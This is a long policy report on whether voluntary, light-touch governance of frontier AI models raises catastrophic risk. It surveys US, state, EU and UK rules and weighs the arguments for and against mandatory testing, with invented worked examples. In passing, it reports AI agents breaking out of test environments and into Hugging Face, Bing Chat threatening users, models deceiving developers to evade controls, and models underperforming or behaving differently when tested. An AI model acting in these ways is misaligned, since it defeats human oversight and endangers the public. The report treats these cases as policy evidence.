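# Does light-touch AI governance raise catastrophic risk from frontier models? The arguments and the evidence

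## What light-touch AI governance means and what rules exist now

Light-touch AI governance leaves the companies that build the most capable AI models to decide how to test them, what to tell the government and when to release them. Governments that take this approach sign voluntary agreements with developers and offer to test their models through public bodies, but impose few legal duties. As of December 2026, this description fits the United Kingdom and the United States at federal level. It fits the European Union and a few American states less well because their laws require developers to publish or report certain information, though even there developers don't need approval to release a new model.

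The dispute over light-touch governance is mainly about catastrophic risk. Critics argue that without required testing and reporting, a dangerous capability is more likely to go unnoticed. Defenders reply that the tests are too immature to write into law and that mandates carry their own risks. Judging these arguments requires knowing what the rules are, and people often get them wrong, especially the 2023 US executive order.

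### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Most lawmakers define it by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold as efficiency improves but not lower it, even if models trained with less computation became dangerous.

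Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of human control over AI systems. The legal version in the bill is tighter in some ways and looser in others. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

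- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a person, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the scenarios usually called catastrophes, but the single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates over many small events.

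Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or unsafe behaviour before its developer releases it to customers. Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for any purpose other than evaluation. A rule that applies only at deployment therefore does not cover a model that a company runs only internally, for research or to write its own software, however capable the model is.

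A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give test results or incident reports to a public body. Officials can receive test results before anything has gone wrong. A law that requires only incident reports does little to reveal a hidden capability before release, because incidents can be reported only after they happen.

### A scale of strictness

The loosest option on the scale imposes no duty, so a developer may skip testing without telling anyone. Under voluntary testing, a public body examines a model if the developer agrees. A duty to publish a safety framework requires the developer to state which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The developer still largely chooses the content, but a regulator can then hold it to what it published. A duty to report requires the developer to give information to officials. Under an independent audit, an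 outsider checks the developer's claims. The strictest option is a release gate, which bars a developer from releasing a model until the model passes a test or a review.

Real laws don't fit this scale exactly. The EU requires developers of the largest models to run tests but doesn't require them to pass any, so its law falls somewhere between reporting and a gate. Some governments also have, or want, the power to stop a model already in use. This differs from a gate because the developer doesn't have to wait for permission and can go ahead until an official finds grounds to intervene.

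| Regime | Legal force in December 2026 | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | None since January 2025 | Duty to report, including safety test results |
| US government agreements with developers (2024 and May 2026) | Voluntary | Voluntary testing |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) and the August 2026 framework | Voluntary for developers | Voluntary testing, for cyber capabilities only |
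| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Promise of an outside audit, without a duty |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Bill, not law | Independent audit, plus an emergency power to stop a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Duty to publish a framework and to report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duty to publish a framework and to report incidents |
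| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Close relative of the California and New York laws |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Duty to test and to report incidents, plus a power to order a model off the market |
| UK testing by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Voluntary testing |

None of them is a release gate.

### What the 2023 order did, and what its revocation removed

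Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful AI models report on their work, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to report their training plans and security, who held a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Contrary to a common belief, the order did not require a powerful model to pass a government safety test before release, so President Trump did not abolish such a requirement.

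The duty applied above 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to share its test results, but it did not have to reach a particular score or wait for a reply before release. Until the government's standards institute had written guidance on red-teaming, the company had to share only the results of tests it had chosen to run under the order. The White House fact sheet of October 2023 probably encouraged the confusion, since it said these measures would ensure that systems were safe before companies made them public.

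It is less clear how far the reporting duty took effect. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used its powers to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers above the threshold and owners of the largest computing clusters, but it never finalized the rule.

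Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports and the mandate for the unfinished quarterly rule. It left in place the Defense Production Act and the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body. On the scale above, federal policy fell from a thinly implemented duty to report to voluntary testing. This was a real loss of information for the government, but a smaller loss than abolishing a gate would have been.

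### Federal policy from 2025 to the end of 2026

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name signalled a change of priorities, but the body could not compel companies to submit to tests before or after the change. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, several more large firms, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. These agreements did not cover every firm, and in a voluntary scheme the firms that stay out matter as much as those that join.

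The main federal instrument now is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days, and may then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

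The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the other trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also reports, so the interval before the public gets the model may be longer. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a window before public release, and Breaking Defense (2026) places it "prior to publication". Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. The draft that Trump had declined to sign in May had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

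The order requires the NSA to run the benchmarking process but gives it no power to demand a model. Breaking Defense argues that developers cannot opt out of the benchmarking, but they can decline to share their models. The agency would then presumably have to wait until it could obtain the model like any other customer, which is too late for a test before release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That clause stops agencies from interpreting the order as allowing them to require approval before release, though it does not prevent Congress from enacting such a requirement.

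A further difficulty is that the threshold is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's public criteria. There is good reason to classify a detailed test of hacking ability, since attackers could use it as a guide, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

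The framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It covers only offensive cyber capability. It does not cover how useful a model would be to someone making a biological weapon, or its tendency to escape its developer's control, though developers can still agree to such tests with CAISI.

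On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed another voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had called the heads of the laboratories to a White House meeting after a month of disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of test environments, and after OpenAI had cancelled a release over safety concerns. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor ranks higher on the scale than anything else in current federal policy, but the promise has no legal force, as Trump acknowledged by calling it "morally binding".

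### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would turn much of this into law. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, in tiers set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Every developer of a frontier model would publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities and risks, before or at deployment, and would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Large developers (revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years) would also publish a safety framework and follow it. They would pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Very large developers (revenues above $5 billion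 and at least $10 billion spent) would retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, and a weak framework is easy to follow. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a verification organisation would have the harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no method for that comparison, and each organisation would propose its own benchmarks when it applies for a licence.

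Even then, the developer would decide whether to release the model, and the government could step in only after someone noticed a danger. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and at a hearing the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

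The definition of a reportable incident matters for the same reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, it includes loss of control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but it has a broader exclusion for testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing and must involve a system that the company offers to others. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill may well not have covered the breach that prompted it, because the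 breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on H.R. 9925 beyond referral to committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

The sharpest disagreement is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' June draft went further and would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preempt less than the introduced bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)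 describes it as "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The text of the new version has not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him now that Democrats have won both chambers.

The change could matter a good deal for safety. A uniform federal ceiling would replace the strictest state's requirements, whereas a federal floor would let that state keep setting the standard for any company that does business there. Industry dislikes a floor for that reason. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, the trade association head Matt Schruers asked for one harmonised national standard, while the privacy advocate Alan Butler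 wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

### The states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for most of what the states have done. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require outside audits or give the state any say over a model's release.

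New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois SB 315 with these two laws as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause targets.

The federal executive has tried to block such laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that this order and later federal moves against state laws are not statutes, so SB 53 is still binding. Political pressure has worked better. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill much like California's, which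 required a published safety plan and incident reports within 15 days, passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act is the strictest regime in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover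 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers do not need approval before launching a model, and the Commission can use its strongest powers only once it has reason for concern.

Britain's well-known testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has no law to back it and examines models with their developers' consent. Ministers had led people to expect a comprehensive AI bill, but it has never arrived, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A backbench bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence went before the Commons in September. It would go well beyond a release gate, but it lacks government support, and backbench bills without that support rarely pass.

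The government's tone changed at the end of November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself with little human involvement, and proposed four guardrails for an international "Manchester Compact", which he hopes G20 leaders will agree in November 2027. For now, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The guardrails might in time include duties for companies, since one calls for prompt incident reporting and another for independent experts to check how developers manage risk. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* presents them as including such duties already. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

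Later that week, on 4 December, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Buckingham Palace, including representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting was not a summit of governments and produced no treaty. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that convenes American and European leaders, used it to publish ten non-binding principles. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design".

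## The two arguments and the premises they rest on

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, and British and US federal policy does not require the developer to test it first. Critics say this makes a catastrophe more likely. Their argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false. Defenders of light-touch rules dispute some of those premises and add that mandates could also do harm.

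### The case against light-touch rules

In full, the argument runs:

1. A frontier model can acquire dangerous capabilities that its developer did not intend.
2. Developers in competition with one another test less, or disclose less, than society needs.
3. Required testing and reporting would reveal dangers that voluntary arrangements miss.
4. Someone able to protect the public would act on what came to light.

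If all four hold, light-touch rules put more dangerous models into use without adequate protection than stricter rules would.

The claim that capabilities can appear unplanned has good technical support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot always predict what a newly trained model will do. Training rewards a model for something measurable, such as predicting the next word of a text, which only partly matches what the developer wants.

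It is much less certain how often the unplanned capabilities are dangerous, and some critics of mandates doubt that a model can be called dangerous at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In their example of a phishing attack, a criminal uses AI to collect public details about an employee and write a convincing email. Each step is innocent by itself, and the model has no way to distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. If most threats are like this, testing the model is the wrong way to find them. The objection seems weaker for a capability with few innocent uses, such as coaching a novice through the production of a weapon, though even there Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on other defences, such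 as controls on the purchase of dangerous materials.

The premise about competition combines two claims. The first is that companies test too little. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The second claim is that companies keep quiet about what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. The paper also cites standard legal advice that engineers should not put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Where no law requires a company to document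 risks, doing so mainly exposes it to legal liability.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that races to the bottom on safety are common in industrial history. But they think reckless companies sometimes lose out in the market, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. However, a regulator had the power to take away Cruise's licence. A car crash is also visible and easy to trace to the car's maker, whereas customers can't react to a hidden capability in an AI model until someone uses it.

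Supporters of mandates expect them to uncover more than voluntary cooperation does. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, based their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on this expectation. It would bar the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer joined a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed out products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". Such a law would cover firms that refuse to cooperate voluntarily, and would also give testers material that developers can now withhold.

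Tests required by law are not necessarily independent, however. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for evaluators and create a register of them. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator involved in both laws, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told a panel that legislators there are also weighing how to handle companies that choose and pay their own auditors, as well as whether to make audits mandatory. An auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract may find little that the developer would not have reported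 anyway.

The last premise, that someone would act, gets less attention and may be the weakest. A worrying result protects nobody unless someone acts on it. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) criticizes the federal plan for early government access on this point, writing that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". She also objects that the public now depends on the discretion of a few executives, even when they use it well, and she allows that Anthropic may have done so when it withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants both mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

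Even decisive action might have only a temporary effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, holding back a dangerous model would delay access to similar capabilities by only a few months. That delay could still be useful if hospitals, banks and software makers used it to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could help defenders in this way.

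### The reply

The case for leaving testing to developers has five premises:

1. Existing tests miss a good deal and can mislead.
2. The leading developers already test their models.
3. A mandate would freeze poor methods in law.
4. A mandate would give false assurance.
5. A mandate would favour established companies.

On this view, compulsory testing would cost a lot, add little safety and perhaps take some away.

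These premises often rest on a more general demand that the government show a risk is real before regulating it. Casper and colleagues collect examples. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The same year, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the dangers of advanced models, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from them. Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His two laws of 2026 suggest that he objected more to that particular bill than to outside scrutiny in general.

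Narayanan and Kapoor defend the demand on principle. They consider a measure more extraordinary, and so in need of stronger justification, the more it relies on harms nobody has yet observed, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, and bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process. Requiring approval for every new release would be extraordinary in the first two ways, since it would restrict companies in order to stop criminals from misusing their products. In the earlier essay, they also argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

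There is wide agreement that the tests are poor, including among people who run them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says accuracy is getting worse as testers move from single models to systems of many interacting AI agents: "It's a mess." Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model can appear more capable than it is by taking shortcuts through a multiple-choice test, and in experiments some models have performed worse under test than elsewhere. Researchers have measured how often tests fail under controlled conditions, and those rates matter more than the fact that tests can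 fail.

Bengio and colleagues also record that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These cases suggest that a company can look for danger and act on it without a legal duty, but they don't cover the companies that do less.

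The point is also in tension with the complaint about test quality. If today's tests are too unreliable for a government to use, a developer's voluntary tests should not reassure anyone either. A defender can answer that developers know their models best and can change a bad test overnight, which Congress cannot do. The argument then depends on whether a mandate would lock in current testing methods.

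Some mandates would write rules into law that are hard to update. Many laws apply only to developers whose models used more than a set amount of computation in training, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the models it covers, but both houses of Congress would have to approve the change. The bill would also give the Department of Energy only 90 days to start testing. A better-drafted law could require testing and leave the methods to a body that can revise them. At the panel that Keith covered, the industry representative Matt Schruers suggested drawing on standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, though he wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before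 requiring one.

The worry is that regulation favours established companies. Fixed compliance costs weigh more on small firms, and if only a few firms can afford a licence, the market becomes more concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor also see concentration as a safety problem, because when thousands of applications run on one model, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them. Rules with size thresholds, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, reduce the burden on small firms.

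The other part is capture, in which regulated companies come to control their regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work that found AI regulation vulnerable to capture, including through the volume and technical complexity of what companies submit. But voluntary schemes can also be captured. Hatheway objected to the federal plan partly because the companies under review would help design the review.

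### How a test could make things worse

According to the false-assurance argument, a testing mandate could leave the public less safe even if the test cost nothing. People take precautions because they are unsure whether a model is safe, and an official pass reduces that doubt. The developer may cut its own testing back to what the law requires. A power company may put off work on its defences because the government has examined the model, and officials may move on to other things. These cutbacks do little harm if the test is good, but a poor test does not justify them.

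Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument against restricting who can obtain powerful AI, including through licensing. "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint," they write. They would instead spread defences across society. They also think restricting access draws attention away from those defences, so the damage is greater when the restrictions fail.

Even a voluntary test can mislead people. The 2023 White House fact sheet presented a duty to share test results as a guarantee that models would be safe, and a company can advertise a voluntary government test the same way. The danger is greater when the verdict carries more authority. It is greatest for a release gate, where the government in effect vouches for the product, and smaller for a reporting duty, where officials receive the results and their limitations but certify nothing.

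### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major legislation takes years. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late to prevent harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend which mistake to risk.

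The dilemma is worse for catastrophic risk than for ordinary product safety. Regulators can learn about product safety from frequent small accidents, but a clean record is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes made engineers more likely to neglect warnings. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not show that the request is wrong for AI. Some of the academics who make it have no product to protect.

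The dilemma between acting early and waiting for evidence is sharpest if governments can only wait for others to produce that evidence. Much of the relevant information already exists in companies' test results and incident logs. A rule requiring companies to disclose it would let governments act early and get evidence sooner. But more evidence would not be enough by itself, because companies would still be under pressure to release models quickly even after everyone understood the risk.

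### Do immature tests argue against requiring them?

Whether the immaturity of the tests is a reason to delay a law depends on what the law would use them for. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring the packet to list its ingredients is process regulation. They accept that weak science can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that "the exact opposite applies to process regulation", because process rules produce the missing knowledge. Their list of 15 measures includes model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

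Compulsory testing can be either process regulation or substantive regulation. A duty to run tests and report the results is process regulation, and it is useful even when the tests are bad, because officials would learn how badly and in what ways they fail. A duty to pass is substantive and requires a test that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Casper and colleagues somewhat understate the burden of process rules by treating it as paperwork. Registration takes little effort, but a serious outside assessment of a frontier model takes scarce experts and a lot of computing time, and its value depends on the same immature testing methods.

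The two camps disagree less about reporting than the public argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, compulsory reports of adverse events and whistleblower protection, which they think would help however AI develops, and their second essay lists auditing among the points both camps accept. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that large developers and safety advocates both back disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing, the best-known academic one, therefore does not support a policy of imposing no duties at all. Defending that policy requires a stronger claim, such as Casado's that even modest new rules should wait until the extra risk is known.

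Immature testing can also justify a stricter rule. If a test often misses danger, a clean result proves little, and a cautious regulator might keep a model off the market until its developer could make a positive case for its safety. Hatheway points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. But drug companies have an accepted way to show that a product is safe enough, whereas no AI developer can yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Requiring that assurance before release would amount to a ban, while accepting less might let nearly every model through and give false assurance.

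People who agree about the quality of the tests can therefore still disagree about the rule, because they differ over whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a useful one. Improving the tests is less contentious. A bipartisan Senate bill, the TEST AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy build facilities for developing ways to measure AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*. An earlier version cleared a committee in the previous Congress but never received a floor vote.

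### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the share of new models that have a dangerous capability, *d* the chance that testing detects it, and *a* the chance that detection leads to adequate protection, such as stronger safeguards or a cancelled release. Then:

share of releases with an unprotected dangerous capability = *p*(1 − *d* × *a*)

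The product *d* × *a* is the chance that a danger is both found and dealt with. A cancelled release counts here as protected. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous capability (*p* = 10%) and that everyone acts on every detection (*a* = 1). If developers' own tests catch 70% of cases, 3% of releases have an unprotected dangerous capability. If a compulsory outside test then catches half of what the developers miss, total detection rises to 85% and the unprotected share falls to 1.5%.

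False assurance can reverse the result. If developers rely on the outside test and let their own detection fall to 50%, and the outsiders catch only a tenth of what developers miss, total detection is 55%. The unprotected share is then 4.5%, compared with 3% without a mandate. The outsiders would have to catch 40% of the developers' misses to bring the share back to 3%.

| Invented case | Total detection (*d*) | Unprotected share if *a* = 1 | Unprotected share if *a* = 0.5 |
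|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests only | 70% | 3% | 6.5% |
| Outside test catches half of the misses | 85% | 1.5% | 5.75% |
| Developers relax, and the outside test catches a tenth of the misses | 55% | 4.5% | 7.25% |

The last column assumes that only half of detections lead to adequate protection, which cuts the benefit of the good outside test from 1.5 percentage points to 0.75. Even perfect detection would then leave 5% of releases unprotected, whereas acting on every detection would bring the share down to 3% without better tests. A reporting duty mainly affects *d*, and affects *a* only to the extent that publicity or embarrassment moves a developer to act. A release gate, or a power to stop a model, affects *a* directly.

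Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any figure for *p*, since they hold that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis in past cases or in theory. But if *a* stays the same, a mandate helps when it raises total detection and hurts when it lowers it, whatever the value of *p*. The value of *p* affects how large the effect is, and therefore whether the mandate is worth imposing. If *p* were 1% instead of 10%, the good outside test would gain 0.15 points instead of 1.5.

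The formula counts releases rather than the harm they do, so it gives a model that could help start a pandemic the same weight as one that could shut down a single company. It leaves out false alarms, which are the main drawback of a strict gate, and dangers from internal use. It also assumes that outsiders can catch a fixed share of what developers miss. But if both use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same things, and a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them could fool both.

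Evidence on *p* comes from tests of new models, incidents after release and, less directly, expert estimates. The cleanest measure of *d* comes from experiments in which researchers already know what a model can do. Economic models predict whether developers would relax under a mandate. Comparisons of what companies publish with and without a legal duty show how much outsiders would learn without a mandate. The best evidence on *a* is what developers and governments did after a test went badly, and the experience of industries whose inspectors can withhold a licence.

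## What economic models of testing, liability and competition predict

Most economic models of AI regulation start from the premise that a company earns the profit from a risky release but bears only a small part of the harm. Economists disagree about which rule corrects this problem, and their answers depend on their assumptions about how good tests are, whether anyone can undo a release, and how much rivals know about each other.

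### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that first chooses how novel its AI system will be. More novel systems are more useful, but their side effects are harder to predict. The developer can then sell to everyone at once, or sell to a small group, see what harm results and decide whether to continue. This "beta test" is closer to a limited release than to the laboratory tests that CAISI and AISI run.

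Let *u* be the value of a licence to its user, *N* the number of households, and *h* the harm that each additional user is expected to cause each household. The developer suffers the harm as one household would. In simplified form, releasing to everyone at once benefits society only if

*u* ≥ (*N* + 1) × *h*

An unregulated developer, however, releases whenever *u* ≥ *h*. In an invented example with 1,000 households, a licence is worth $100 and each user has a 1% chance of costing every household $50. The expected harm per user is 50 cents per household, or about $500 in total. Society would want a test first, but the developer weighs only its own 50 cents of expected harm against $100 of revenue.

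| Rule | Cost per user the developer expects before a test | Developer's first step | If a test reveals the $50 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test duty, no liability | $0.50 | Releases to everyone | Keeps selling |
| Compulsory test, no liability | $0.50 | Tests, as required | Keeps selling |
| Full liability | $500.50 | Tests by choice | Withdraws |
| Liability up to revenue | $1.50 | Releases to everyone | Withdraws |
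| Compulsory test, liability up to revenue | $1.50 | Tests, as required | Withdraws |

If testing is compulsory but there is no liability, the test reveals the harm but the developer keeps selling, because its own $50 loss is less than its $100 of revenue. In the detection formula above, the test raises *d* but leaves *a* too low. Full liability would solve the problem, but no company can pay more than it has. If the most the developer can lose to claims is its $100 of revenue, a 1% chance of disaster adds only $1 to its expected costs, so it skips the test. But once a test has revealed the harm, even this limited liability would take all its revenue, so it stops selling. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended combining compulsory testing with liability, which comes close to the best outcome when testing causes little delay.

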